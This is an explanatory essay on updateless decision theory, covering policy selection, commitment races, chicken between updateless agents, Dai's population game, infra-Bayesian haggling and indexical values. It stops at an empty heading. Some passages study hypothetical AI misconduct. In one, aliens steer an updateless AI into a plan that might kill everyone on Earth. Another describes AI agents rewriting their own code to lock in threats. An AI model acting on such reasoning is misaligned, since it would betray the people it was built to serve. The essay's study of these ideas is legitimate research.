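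So the agent could be updateless about mathematical facts too. It would choose its policy using the beliefs it had before doing the relevant calculation, and the policy would assign an action to every possible result. Suppose the agent thinks, before it runs the predictor, that the predictor will foresee its policy with 99% accuracy. "Take one box, whatever the calculation shows" is then worth $990,000 and "take both, whatever it shows" is worth $11,000, as in the original problem. Before working out the human's number in the number game, the agent would consider how that number depends on its policy, and it could then decide to refuse a 9.

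The proof-searching versions of the agent can't choose not to run the simulation, because they act on the first suitable proof they find, however they find it. An agent that doesn't run it also can't treat a 3 differently from a 9. Knowing the human's number does the agent no harm if it uses the knowledge only in ways it would have chosen beforehand.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Abram Demski, 2017) describes a way to build such an agent using a logical inductor. This is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market in which traders bet on them. The probabilities improve the longer it runs. The agent first runs the inductor briefly and uses the rough probabilities to pick a policy. The policy is a program that takes the inductor's later, better probabilities as input and returns an action. If the full run has n stages, the agent might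 choose its policy at about stage log n, which is roughly stage 20 in a run of a million stages.

This solves "agent simulates predictor" if the agent chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to reproduce the choice. The agent doesn't yet know what the predictor will do, but it can see that the prediction will follow its policy, so it picks a policy of taking one box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the agent does best to take one box just over 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise, which adds almost $50 on average to its million.

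The same method makes the agent pay in a counterfactual mugging where Omega uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, if the digit is too hard to compute at the early stage.

### How early to choose

This method doesn't specify when the agent should choose its policy. If it waits too long, it will already have worked out the prediction or the digit, and it will two-box or refuse to pay. If it chooses too soon, it commits to a policy based on inductor beliefs that are close to noise. Choosing earlier makes the agent updateless about more calculations, but it also has to take stranger possibilities seriously. Demski thinks this trade-off is real. He calls his own solution a dirty trick because it gives correct answers without explaining which knowledge an agent should ignore.

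Commenters on his post looked for a way around the problem. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the start and decide what to do as soon as it detected one. Demski answered that the agent's first beliefs would be too poor to recognise a mugging. Richard Ngo proposed an even earlier stage, in which the agent would decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that extra stages give more protection against learning too much, but also mean that the agent makes more decisions when it knows too little.

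Soto thinks there can be no general solution. To know exactly which facts to leave out, an agent must either have thought about them already, in which case it has updated on them, or have been lucky with its prior.

In one of Demski's examples, someone writes an agent to get flowers planted, examines its code carefully, and runs it only if it will predictably plant them. Planting them is somewhat bad for the agent, but less bad than never existing. To choose a policy of planting, the agent has to decide at a stage when it doesn't yet know that it exists. It may never have been at such a stage if its starting axioms include facts about itself or if it has its sense data from the beginning.

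In a later comment, Demski says that an AI that leaves out too much might give up control to beings that, as far as we can tell, don't exist, while one that leaves out too little might miss opportunities to cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does. He would prefer a method that respects human intuitions about which things to be updateless about, though he doesn't claim to have one. An agent that chooses too early may also keep acting on mistaken mathematics long after finding the mistake, and its losses can add up if the same problem keeps coming back.

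### Too updateless or not updateless enough

The agent in the number game loses because it isn't updateless enough. It treats the 9 as settled and picks the best response to it, as an agent following CDT or EDT would if it had the same simulation. The case therefore doesn't support theories that update on everything, but it does count against the early formal versions of UDT, which were supposed to pick the best policy ex ante and can pick a worse one in this game.

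The agent that fails in the proof-searching version of Newcomb's problem may have an excuse. A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* notes that the agent can't prove from its own axioms that the predictor's stronger axioms are consistent. The agent therefore has no proof that the predictor forecasts correctly, and one could argue that it should take both boxes. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box would bring it nothing, instead of proving that it would bring a million.

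Demski's version makes this excuse much weaker, because a logical inductor with enough computing power learns to trust the results of stronger axioms. But even with better evidence that the predictor is reliable, an agent that simply picks the best action by its final beliefs can't see how the prediction depends on its policy, since it already knows the prediction.

Another defence appears in the discussion of *Identity and quining in UDT*, where a commenter argues that any decision algorithm must lose on some problem, because Omega can always design one to defeat it. If so, a single loss does not condemn a theory. This is a fair point, but nobody designed the number game to defeat one particular algorithm. It disadvantages anyone who learns the other player's number and writes the best reply.

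Ordinary bargaining has the same structure. *Ultimatum Game* gives the example of a used-car sale that would create $3,000 of value for the buyer and seller together. If the buyer credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300, the seller must accept a tenth of that value or lose the sale. A seller known to accept any profitable offer can expect many buyers to be stubborn in this way.

Being updateless about mathematics would protect the agent from people who respond to its policy, if someone could say which calculations the agent should leave out. Dai wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that he was not sure updateless decision theory was on the right track, though he thought it had exposed problems few people had considered.

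With the remedy, the agent's best policy by its own values, against a human who will adjust to it, is to write 9 every time, which leaves her with $1 rather than an even split. The agent would then take from her what she took from it, but only if she gave way. If she also refused to let the other player's number influence hers, both would write 9 and get nothing. Two updateless agents risk this outcome when they meet.

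## Two updateless agents in a game of chicken

The danger that two updateless agents face in the number game is easier to see in chicken, where each driver can go straight or swerve. With these illustrative payoffs, A's comes first in each cell:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | $2, $2 | $1, $4 |
| A goes straight | $4, $1 | −$10, −$10 |

A driver should do the opposite of what the other will do. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by changing alone. Chicken has two obvious ones: A goes straight while B swerves, or the reverse. In a third, each driver goes straight at random with probability 2/13. They then average about $1.85 each and crash in one game out of 42. The payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the drivers will end up in.

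### One bully or two

Suppose A is updateless, while B updates on what it learns and can work out A's policy. If A's policy is to go straight whatever B does, B can swerve and get $1 or go straight and lose $10. B swerves, and A gets $4. A is using the same firmness that deters blackmailers to take money from someone who has threatened nobody. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Abram Demski (2019) says that an updateless agent has an advantage over updateful ones in such games, since it can bully them or commit itself to ignoring bullies.

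Now suppose that B might be updateless too. Let u be the probability, under A's prior, that B has already settled on going straight regardless. Otherwise B will find out A's policy and make the best reply to it. A policy of going straight is then worth

4(1 − u) − 10u = 4 − 14u

dollars on average. A policy of swerving is worth $1, because B goes straight in either case. Going straight is better if u is below about 21%. If B starts with a similar prior and makes the same calculation, both go straight and lose $10. Neither has made a mistake in its arithmetic, but each was wrong about the other and had chosen a policy that took no account of what it might find out.

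Identical agents don't have this problem. If A knows that B runs the same algorithm in the same situation, it compares −$10 for "both go straight" with $2 for "both swerve", and it swerves. (Going straight at random about 4% of the time would earn it two cents more.) If the two can see the same coin toss, they can use it to decide who swerves, and each gets $2.50 on average. Updateless agents risk crashing when their code or priors differ.

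### Which equilibrium?

Demski compares two updateless agents to people who write their decisions on slips of paper without seeing each other's. Any two players who move at the same time have to guess what the other will do, but ordinary players can base their guesses on how such games have gone before. An updateless agent's policy can also use experience, but the agent has to choose the policy before it has that experience, and the other player is trying to anticipate that choice.

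Most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium have them play the game many times, in reality or in imagination, and adjust as they learn. Demski therefore thinks that selecting an equilibrium requires some form of updating. But repetition also lets players reward and punish one another. By a result in game theory called the folk theorem, a repeated game can then have an enormous range of equilibria, some of them terrible. In repeated chicken, for example, two patient drivers could crash in every thirteenth round and both swerve in the others, averaging about $1.08 a round. Neither would gain by breaking the pattern if the other would respond by going straight forever, since the best reply to that earns only $1 a round.

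Updateless agents were supposed to avoid such outcomes by recognising each other and cooperating. The best models of this use programs that search for proofs about each other. One, called FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Demski points out that calculating FairBot's behaviour step by step looks like a repeated game in which it cooperates until the other player defects, and then always defects. So even this way of cooperating resembles learning from experience, with stages of a proof in place of rounds.

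Demski also considers the case where each agent wants to settle its policy before the other does. Each would like to understand how the other will respond to every policy it might adopt, but it must do so without letting the other's choice influence its own. Each has more options to consider and less time to consider them. He calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". A single updateless agent can coordinate with its possible future selves because they share a prior. Two separate agents may have formed similar beliefs from years in the same world, but if they set aside what they have learned, there is no reason to expect their priors to match.

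A commenter on Demski's post thought that an updateless agent could defend itself with a policy of crashing into any opponent that had turned itself into a madman because it expected the agent to swerve. The policy would remove the opponent's reason for becoming a madman. Another commenter asked how a human should play against the proof-searching version of UDT. The human could refuse to swerve, and the agent would prove this and swerve, just as the early formal versions write 1 in the number game. To follow the crashing policy instead, the agent would have to be updateless about mathematics and also know that the madman used to be sane.

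### Racing to commit

In chicken, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences will often have a reason to make such commitments as early as possible. He calls these agents bullies because they will threaten anyone likely to give in and not retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats when their reputation isn't at stake. So whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

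An agent moves "first" if the other agent learns of its commitment before making one itself, which has little to do with who commits earlier in time. The other agent may learn of the commitment by reasoning about what the first agent is likely to do. Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, which gives agents a reason to do it before they have thought very much.

In Kokotajlo's example of how this could end in disaster, two artificial agents separately commit to resisting and punishing bullying, but they have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. One thinks it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other thinks it means demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get.

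These can differ a lot. Suppose that A can gain x and B can gain y from a deal, where y is at most 10 and 2x + y is at most 20. Each could get at most 10. The Nash solution gives A 5 and B 10, for a product of 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them about 6.7. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, A demands 6.7 and B demands 10, which no deal can provide. Each regards the other's demand as bullying and punishes it, though both meant only to defend a reasonable standard of fairness.

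Agents clever enough to be dangerous might see this coming and still commit too soon. According to Kokotajlo, they have a reason to think longer, but they also have a reason to commit before the other side does, and the second pushes them to act sooner than is good for them collectively. To the objection that people rarely ruin each other with threats, he answers that an artificial agent could bind itself much more firmly than a person can, by altering its code. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one, and he doesn't claim that disaster is likely. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he now says he is glad that he had no way of binding himself.

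Attempts to solve this have had mixed results. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, from April 2025, began with the idea that an agent can resist this pressure by committing itself before it simulates the other. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal could stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

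### Can it hurt to know more?

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that commitment races reflect a trade-off that every agent faces. An agent can adapt its actions to what it learns, but then anyone who can predict how it will adapt can exploit it. For example, a driver whose policy is to go straight only if the other will swerve never crashes into a committed opponent, but an opponent who knows this policy will go straight and take the $4. A driver that always goes straight can't be exploited this way, but it crashes into anyone with the same policy.

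Learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use doesn't help, because that decision would depend on what the agent had learned. Choosing which mathematical facts to leave out has the same problem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky said he didn't recognise this picture of updateless agents as afraid to learn things. He argued that updatelessness is the kind of thinking that protects an agent from being harmed by what it knows. An updateless agent responds to new information as its past self would have wanted, so in his view it never needs to stay ignorant. Information should harm it only if some perverse agent punishes it for having learned something, and that agent should itself end up worse off for doing so.

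Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn as much as it likes, and admitted that he had exaggerated its fear of information for lay readers. He said the trade-off concerns whether the agent should let its actions depend on what it learns. The agent has to decide this from its prior, and agents with different priors will decide differently. With the payoffs above, a driver that puts the chance of meeting a committed opponent at 5% expects to gain $3.30 from going straight regardless of what it sees, while one that puts it at 40% expects to lose $1.60. Two drivers that both start at 5% can both go straight and collide, even if they watch each other the whole time. Yudkowsky is right that looking harms neither of them, but his reply doesn't show that their policies will be compatible.

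Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem by itself. A better Go player finds it easier to beat a given human but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Cleverer agents can think of better ways to coordinate, but also of better ways to get a little more than their share. He adds that agents may fix their policies early, while they still have odd beliefs about each other, and then never let later evidence change those policies.

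A commenter suggested a compromise in which an agent is updateless about what it observes but updates on what it calculates. Agents would then have no reason to avoid thinking, but they would refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging that used a digit of π. Soto doubted that one can always separate calculation from observation. He worried more that an agent might give up the advantage of committing early and then meet others that had kept it.

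Another suggestion was to choose randomly between going straight and swerving against a committed driver, as an agent can respond randomly to a greedy number. If the agent goes straight with probability p, the committed driver averages 4 − 14p dollars. When p is above about 11%, this is less than the $2.50 the driver could get by agreeing to toss a coin. At that threshold, the policy costs the agent about $1.18 each time it meets a driver that commits anyway, since it loses 18 cents on average and could have earned $1 by swerving. Soto asked why an agent that already knows the other driver will go straight should want to do this. He also thought the other driver might be punishing standards of fairness that differ from its own, in which case the agent's threat would have the wrong effect.

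### A few defectors among cooperators

An updateless agent risks losing to another updateless agent in chicken. Wei Dai described a population in which updateless agents regularly do worse than CDT agents. He first raised the problem in 2009 with a three-player game. Omega has built two artificial agents that follow timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's that also treats a choice as the output of an algorithm. You design the third agent, and the other two can read its code. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma, without telling them whom they are facing.

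If both agents cooperate, each gets 5, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Suppose you submit a CDT agent. Each of Omega's agents is equally likely to face the other one or yours, so it expects 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. It therefore cooperates, and your agent gets 6 whenever it plays. If you instead submit an agent like Omega's, it also cooperates and gets only 5.

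Yudkowsky suggested that Omega's agents could refuse to cooperate at all if you submitted a CDT agent, which would give you a reason not to submit one. A commenter replied that processes like random mutation don't respond to incentives. If a child with a CDT mutation grows up unnoticed among cooperators, it will do better than its neighbours for the rest of its life.

The same thing happens in a large population where a share c of the agents follow CDT and the rest are updateless. Random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once, and no agent can tell which theory another follows. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The updateless agents treat their choices as the output of one algorithm. If they cooperate, their average payoff is 3(1 − c), and a CDT agent's is 5(1 − c) + c, or 5 − 4c.

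| Share of CDT agents | Updateless agents get | CDT agents get | Everyone gets if all defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 3.8 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1 |

Cooperating is better for the updateless agents than joint defection when 3(1 − c) > 1, that is, when c is below 2/3. If c were 80%, they would defect, and everyone would get 1.

The updateless agents aren't choosing badly by their own standard. If an updateless agent defected at c = 10%, the others like it would defect for the same reason, and it would get 1 rather than 4.6. But a CDT agent in this population wouldn't want to become updateless, since its payoff would fall from 4.6 to 2.7. Dai thinks this removes a major argument for UDT, that agents who understood the theory would want to adopt it. A CDT agent has a reason to rewrite itself today if it expects a predictor to examine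 it tomorrow, but in this game no one examines the agents.

The CDT agents' advantage also depends on the updateless agents being unable to recognise them. If the updateless agents could, they would cooperate only with one another, and at c = 10% they would average 2.8 while the CDT agents would get 1. The updateless agents in Dai's population get less because they treat many agents' choices as one, not because they refuse to update. The players observe nothing that bears on their choice, so the updateless version of CDT described earlier would defect along with the ordinary CDT agents.

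Some commenters doubted that the case is about decision theory. One proposed a population of only updateless agents, with 99% in blue rooms and 1% in red ones. If the agents in red rooms knew their colour from the start, they could defect against the blue majority, as if they were CDT agents, and average 4.96 while the others got 2.97. But an updateless agent that learned its colour later would judge the policy "defect if red" by its average over both colours, which is 2.99, slightly below the 3 it gets from always cooperating. The commenter concluded that a small group has an advantage when others mistake it for part of their own group, whatever its members believe. Dai answered that the situation isn't symmetrical, because a few updateless agents among CDT agents gain nothing from being in the minority, since everyone else defects.

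This matters if success affects how common each theory becomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes evolutionary games in which players with higher payoffs reproduce faster. In such a game, a few CDT agents would multiply until they made up two thirds of the population. If the updateless agents kept track of the CDT agents' share, they would stop cooperating at that point, and everyone would get 1.

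### Haggling with a rock

Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematics of learning agents, thinks problems like Dai's count against the early formal versions of UDT but not against the idea behind them. Her alternative comes from infra-Bayesian learning, in which a hypothesis can leave part of the world's behaviour unspecified and the agent plans for the worst case the hypothesis allows. Hanna Gabor's *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024), which expands a draft of Kosoy's, explains how such agents would play a repeated game.

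Each agent starts with a finite set of hypotheses about how the others behave. It discards those that conflict with what has happened so far and picks the one under which it can expect the highest payoff, choosing at random according to its prior if several tie. It then plays the best policy for that hypothesis until something contradicts the hypothesis, and chooses again. The set always includes the hypothesis that anything might happen, so the agent always has at least one left.

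In repeated chicken, each agent starts with the hypothesis that it can earn $4 a round. They crash, give up that hypothesis, and try ones with slightly lower payoffs. Their demands become compatible once they total $5 or less a round, which is what the drivers earn together when exactly one swerves. Similar agents should end up taking turns, for an average of $2.50 a round each. If one lowers its demands more slowly, it gets more than half, but the other can always secure $1 a round by swerving.

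The agents must also start following the same pattern at the same time. To coordinate them, Gabor relies on hypotheses that work like passwords, such as "if I make this sequence of moves, the other will start taking turns with me". When two agents happen to complete their passwords together, each finds its hypothesis confirmed and carries on. She conjectures that a game between two such agents will usually end close to an outcome that can't be improved for one without making it worse for the other. Otherwise, one agent gets only what it could have guaranteed itself, and the other makes its best reply.

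Three hagglers can settle on an outcome that they could all improve on. Kosoy had first said that hagglers always reach an efficient outcome, but she withdrew this while working out her answer to Dai. In the three-player version of Dai's prisoner's dilemma, she expects identical hagglers to cooperate. If one lowers its demands much more slowly than the other two, it may defect while they cooperate, and if all three lower their demands at very different speeds, they may all defect. A CDT agent that can exploit two cooperators would therefore lose nothing by becoming a haggler that lowers its demands slowly enough.

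Dai had hoped for a single theory that every agent would have reason to adopt. Kosoy argues that no such theory could also do best against every opponent, and her example is a rock that always goes straight. Any sensible agent swerves when it meets the rock. Suppose an ideal theory X gave a unique answer in every game. Two agents that follow X are in symmetrical positions, so the best they can do is toss a coin for who swerves. With the payoffs above, each gets $2.50 on average. The rock gets $4 against an agent that follows X, so by that measure it is better than the ideal theory.

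The rock does well only while rocks are rare. If a share s of the drivers are rocks, a rock averages 4 − 14s dollars and a follower of X averages 2.5 − 1.5s, so the rock is ahead only if s is below 12%. Kosoy says much the same about priors. The more weight an agent's prior gives to an environment, the better the agent does there, but the less weight is left for other environments. For example, a haggler that expects others to yield does well among the timid, and one that expects stubbornness avoids long fights with the stubborn. She sees no sense in which either prior is better everywhere.

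Dai replied that a rock isn't a decision theory, so it doesn't raise the same puzzle as a CDT agent that prefers to stay as it is. He would also find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior were arbitrary. Kosoy accepts that the prior is subjective, but she expects different reasonable ways of favouring simple hypotheses to lead to similar results.

Haggling supplies the learning that Demski thought was missing, but the algorithm assumes that an agent can recover from any move, so that trying one hypothesis never ruins its chances under another. Real drivers may not survive a crash to play another round. Kosoy hopes to extend the method to single games between agents that can read each other's code, perhaps with stages of reasoning in place of rounds. In a review of Gabor's post, she calls the argument for convergence informal and says that nobody has yet stated even a rigorous conjecture.

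## Serving the values one might have had

The drivers in a game of chicken all want money, and they wanted it before they knew anything about each other, so it is easy to say whether a policy serves their values. But if an updateless agent reasons from an early enough prior, it doesn't know who it is or where it lives, and it may not know what it cares about either. Richard Ngo finds it suspicious that the agent would set aside nearly everything it knows and still keep its utility function.

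In Ngo's example, lollipops are easy to make in world L and paperclips are easy to make in world P. An agent that wants only paperclips finds itself in L, where it meets an agent that wants only lollipops. The lollipop maximiser asks the paperclip maximiser for all its resources. It says that before it knew which world it was in, it committed to giving all its own resources to paperclip maximisers in P, as long as they would give it all of theirs in L.

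Suppose each agent's resources make ten of the easy product or one of the hard one, and the prior gives the two worlds equal weight. The paperclip maximiser's policies then compare as follows:

| Policy | Paperclips in L | Paperclips in P | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep its own resources | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| honour the bargain | 0 | 20 | 10 |

In a counterfactual mugging with a lollipop maximiser in place of Omega, an updateless agent hands everything over. Its utility function counts only paperclips throughout. Ngo thinks this is much the same as handing everything over for the sake of a world in which the agent itself would have cared about something easy to make. On that view, the agent is keeping a bargain with the lollipop maximiser it might have been.

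A commenter objected that an agent that accepts such bargains will be exploited everywhere, since its prior may include all sorts of values that would have been easy to satisfy. Ngo answered that he didn't mean the agent should accept every such bargain. He said it would be nuts to give one's resources to a pain maximiser because it pointed out that pain is easier to create than pleasure. Ordinary utilities can explain part of the difference. A paperclip maximiser has nothing against lollipops, but someone who wants pleasure presumably minds pain, so the pain can lower the deal's utility for her.

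### The other planet

*chantiel's Shortform*, on LessWrong, describes how aliens might use a bargain like this to control an updateless AI on Earth. The AI's utility function is the welfare of creatures in the world it comes from. The aliens run a million times as many AIs with the same utility function, and they build a utopia on their planet if those AIs carry out a plan, S. That utopia is worth 1 to the AIs there. On Earth, S achieves nothing and might kill everyone, while the AI could otherwise build a utopia worth 10.

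From a prior that counts each AI equally, the two options are worth

- carry out S: 0.999999 × 1 + 0.000001 × 0 ≈ 1
- build the utopia on Earth: 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 10 = 0.00001

So the AI on Earth carries out S, however strong its evidence that it is on Earth. An AI that updated would compare 10 with 0 and build the better utopia. With these utilities, an updateless AI builds the better utopia only if its prior probability of being on Earth is above about 9%.

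The calculation assumes that the AI must do the same thing on both planets. Otherwise it could choose to carry out S on the aliens' planet and build the utopia on Earth, which is worth slightly more than either option. The aliens therefore have to keep the AIs from telling the planets apart, or reward their own AIs only if those AIs would also have carried out S on Earth.

This is an informal argument that chantiel posted for comment. One commenter replied that the prior acts as a utility function. Giving the aliens' planet a million times Earth's weight means that the AI should try that much harder to make things go well there. On this view, the AI is best thought of as representing a coalition of everyone it might have been working for. The trade is good if the aliens can offer the coalition more than Earth can, and otherwise the AI will decline it.

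Chantiel agreed that prior probabilities and degrees of caring are almost the same here. A prior that made the AI certain it was on Earth might solve the problem, but "Earth" is hard to define precisely, and an AI so unreasonably certain of this might reason badly about other things. The commenter's reply is also little comfort to people on Earth, who built the AI to work for them but turn out to be a very small part of its coalition.

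### "Me" and "here"

The aliens' scheme works because "the world I come from" refers to different worlds when different AIs use it. Philosophers call words like "I", "here" and "now" indexical. Indexical values are values that depend on such words, and the most familiar kind is selfishness.

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai considers three ways to design a selfish agent. One design gives the agent a utility function over its own perceptions. Another has the agent start out caring about everyone, then stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observations it has. Both kinds of agent refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging, although before the toss they would have wanted to pay. Dai says they are not reflectively consistent, meaning they would change their own design if they could. The third design puts a detailed description of the agent into a utility function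 that never changes. This agent is stable, but people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains.

Selfish values can be unstable even without a predictor. Suppose someone is about to copy a selfish agent, and one of the two copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Beforehand, the agent is equally likely to become either copy, so it expects an average of 1 unit if the chooser gives and 0.5 if the chooser takes. It therefore wants the chooser to give. But the copy that chooses cares only about itself and takes the one unit.

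One commenter suggested that an agent can point to itself without a detailed description, just as a position in a file refers to whatever data is stored there. This explains how a person could be selfish from birth, but it doesn't stop the copies from disagreeing, because the pointer each one inherits refers to a different individual.

An AI that judged its design by its current values would freeze them, replacing "me" with a fixed description of the individual it now cares about. A person might instead decide that her values should never have narrowed, and rewind them to an earlier point. If that point is before her first observation, she is no longer selfish. Dai doesn't know which of these is right. He also considers keeping the inconsistent decision theory, because people may not want one that is too alien.

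Some critics would say that neither copy has anything to fix. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which holds that a person at different times is not, in principle, a single decision-maker. If so, the copy that takes the pleasure has no duty to carry out its predecessor's wishes, and neither does an agent that refuses to pay Omega.

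UDT avoids the problem by ruling out indexical values, which is why it couldn't represent the selfish person in Bomb. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai puts "solves" in quotation marks when he describes this approach. People seem to have indexical values, and UDT provides no guidance on what to do about them.

### Whose values should the policy serve?

According to Vladimir Nesov, UDT was never supposed to follow an agent's current utility function if that had changed. Its early proponents assumed that an agent's preferences stay fixed while its knowledge grows. An agent that updates behaves as though it had stopped caring about possibilities that its evidence rules out, so the proponents went back to the prior to preserve that concern. On this view, a later change in values is a bug that the agent should ignore. This works for an agent that started with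 settled values, but it is less help to a person whose earliest values were those of an infant, or to one whose quick temper binds him to a commitment he no longer agrees with.

Ngo wants the earlier self to choose values as well as actions. He first considered a policy that takes both the agent's observations and its current utility function as input. To compare such policies, the earlier self has to add up the utilities of all the agents it might become, but there is no standard way to weigh one agent's utility against another's. He then tried having the earlier self choose a policy together with a method of learning values, and judge the policy by whatever values the method produced. He gave this up too, because an agent that could choose the values it was judged by could get a perfect score by choosing ones that are satisfied whatever happens.

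In Ngo's final version, the earlier self has its own preferences, including some about how its values should develop, and uses them to choose both the policy and the method. It might therefore tell the later agent to change its utility function. Ngo admits this seems wacky but doubts it is any weirder than telling the agent to change its policy. After all, people got their present values from some process. A commenter replied that ordinary UDT can already do this by treating the learned values as another observation, and thought the proposal still suited rigid values better than ones that develop gradually along with a person's concepts.

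One compromise, raised in the discussion of chantiel's aliens, is for the AI to update on what "Earth" means and on anything else that clarifies its utility function, but remain updateless about everything else. An AI that wakes up on Earth would then work only for Earth. Similarly, children absorb the values around them and don't serve the values they would have absorbed elsewhere. By updating, the AI gives up trades that its earlier self would have welcomed, but it might still make some of them later if it and the other AI could verify each other's reasoning.

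Chantiel worried that such an AI would update on too much. For example, a predictor might put $1,000 in one box and $10 in another if it expects the agent to take only one box, and otherwise leave both empty. The agent can see the $1,000. It might reason that "Earth" evidently means a place where both boxes contain money, and that it should take both because it cares only about Earth. The predictor would foresee this and leave the boxes empty.

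There may also be no clear difference between learning what one values and learning what the world is like. Expected utility depends only on the products P(w) × U(w), so doubling a world's weight in the prior has the same effect on an agent's choices as doubling how much it cares about what happens there. In the counterfactual mugging, we can describe the same agent in two ways:

| Description | Value of paying before the toss | Value after tails, if the agent updates only on its values |
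|---|---|---|
| the coin decides which world is real, and the agent values money in either | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |
| both worlds are real, and the coin decides which one the agent cares about | +$4,950 | −$100 |

Under the first description, the agent has learned a fact about the world, so it ignores the fact and pays. Under the second, it has learned that it cares about the tails world, so it refuses. Yet its choices before the toss would have been the same under both descriptions. The person who proposed the compromise raised this objection and suspected that the proposal might be incoherent, or just a way of backing out of good bargains.

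A similar ambiguity arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem. A woman wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember any other awakening. Each time she wakes, someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 on tails. The ticket is worth buying for anything under 67 cents if she cares about her total winnings, but only for less than 50 cents if she cares about her average winnings per awakening. An observer who sees her pay 60 cents can't tell whether she thinks tails is more likely or is adding up her winnings from both awakenings. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) looks for the right decision in such problems rather than the right probability, and finds that the answer depends on whether the agents are selfish or altruistic towards one another.

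### Puppies and rainbows

Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) proposes a way to protect the values an agent turns out to have without giving up updatelessness altogether. Demski was worried about an AI that has to learn human values. In his example, humans want either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability, and the AI can find out which within three seconds of being switched on. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans want rainbows, while filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they want puppies, because puppies are harder to make.

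If humans care only about the world they live in, an updateless AI has no trouble. But some values extend to worlds other than one's own. A person might care about puppy-like patterns in a mathematical simulation, whether or not anyone ever runs it. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbours". The table shows what each policy is worth on average, and the last column supposes that people care as much about the other world as about their own:

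| Policy | Values concern one's own world | Values concern both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| make what humans in that world want | 95 | 95 |
| make what humans in that world don't want | 0 | 95 |

With nosy values, an updateless AI makes rainbows even after it learns that humans want puppies. Assigning nosy values a probability of zero would avoid this, but Demski thinks human values may well be nosy. He calls the alternative "nice neighbours", and a commenter complained that such neighbours wouldn't care if everyone around them were being tortured.

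Demski treats the possible values as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the AI falls back on π₀, the policy that an agent that updates would follow. Let E_h(π) be the expected utility of a policy π if hypothesis h about human values is correct. The AI then chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over the fallback:

∏ [E_h(π) − E_h(π₀)]

This is the Nash bargaining solution from the previous section, applied to hypotheses within a single agent. No hypothesis may end up worse off than under the fallback. (The formula needs this restriction, as a commenter pointed out, because two losses multiplied together would look like a gain.)

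In the example with nosy values, the fallback is to make what humans want. This scores 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Making more rainbows means making fewer puppies, so raising either score would lower the other, and the AI keeps to the fallback. The average score is 95, which is 5 less than the updateless policy would get.

But the parties do sometimes trade. Suppose an agent will want paperclips if it is in L and lollipops if it is in P, so it always wants the product that is harder to make, and suppose both sets of values are nosy. With the earlier figures, the fallback produces one paperclip in L and one lollipop in P. If the agent instead makes the easy product in each world, it produces ten lollipops in L and ten paperclips in P, and both parties gain 9. Under geometric UDT, the agent should therefore make lollipops in L even though it wants paperclips.

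The resulting policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one hypothesis without being worse for another. Demski points out that such a policy also maximises expected utility under some prior. He calls this the fair prior, as opposed to the honest prior, which represents the agent's actual beliefs. In the nosy example, a fair prior gives rainbows a probability of about 47%, since 0.474 × 100 ≈ 0.526 × 90. Under that prior, making what humans want is as good as any other policy. The honest prior gave rainbows 50%, and that small difference was enough for the AI to ignore puppies completely.

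A commenter thought the AI should just make rainbows. If it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world the AI is in, the AI has no reason to find out, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski agrees if people really want an even split between puppies and rainbows. If the split only reflects their uncertainty about their true values, he thinks the AI should do what is better by those values, whichever they are. But in this example his policy does better than the updateless one only if people really want puppies, in which case they get 90 instead of nothing. If they really want rainbows, they get 100 instead of the 200 the updateless policy would bring. His policy guarantees them at least as much as an AI that updates would give them, but its average is lower than the updateless policy's.

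If two hypotheses about values are exact opposites, no policy can benefit both. At least one factor in the product is then always zero, so the product is zero for every policy, and the AI has no reason to prefer a policy that would do better under all the other hypotheses. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning, where the range of hypotheses may be so broad that each has an exact opposite. He suggests that the policy might only have to be Pareto-optimal for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that the coalition almost certainly includes human values.

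### Declining to pay Omega

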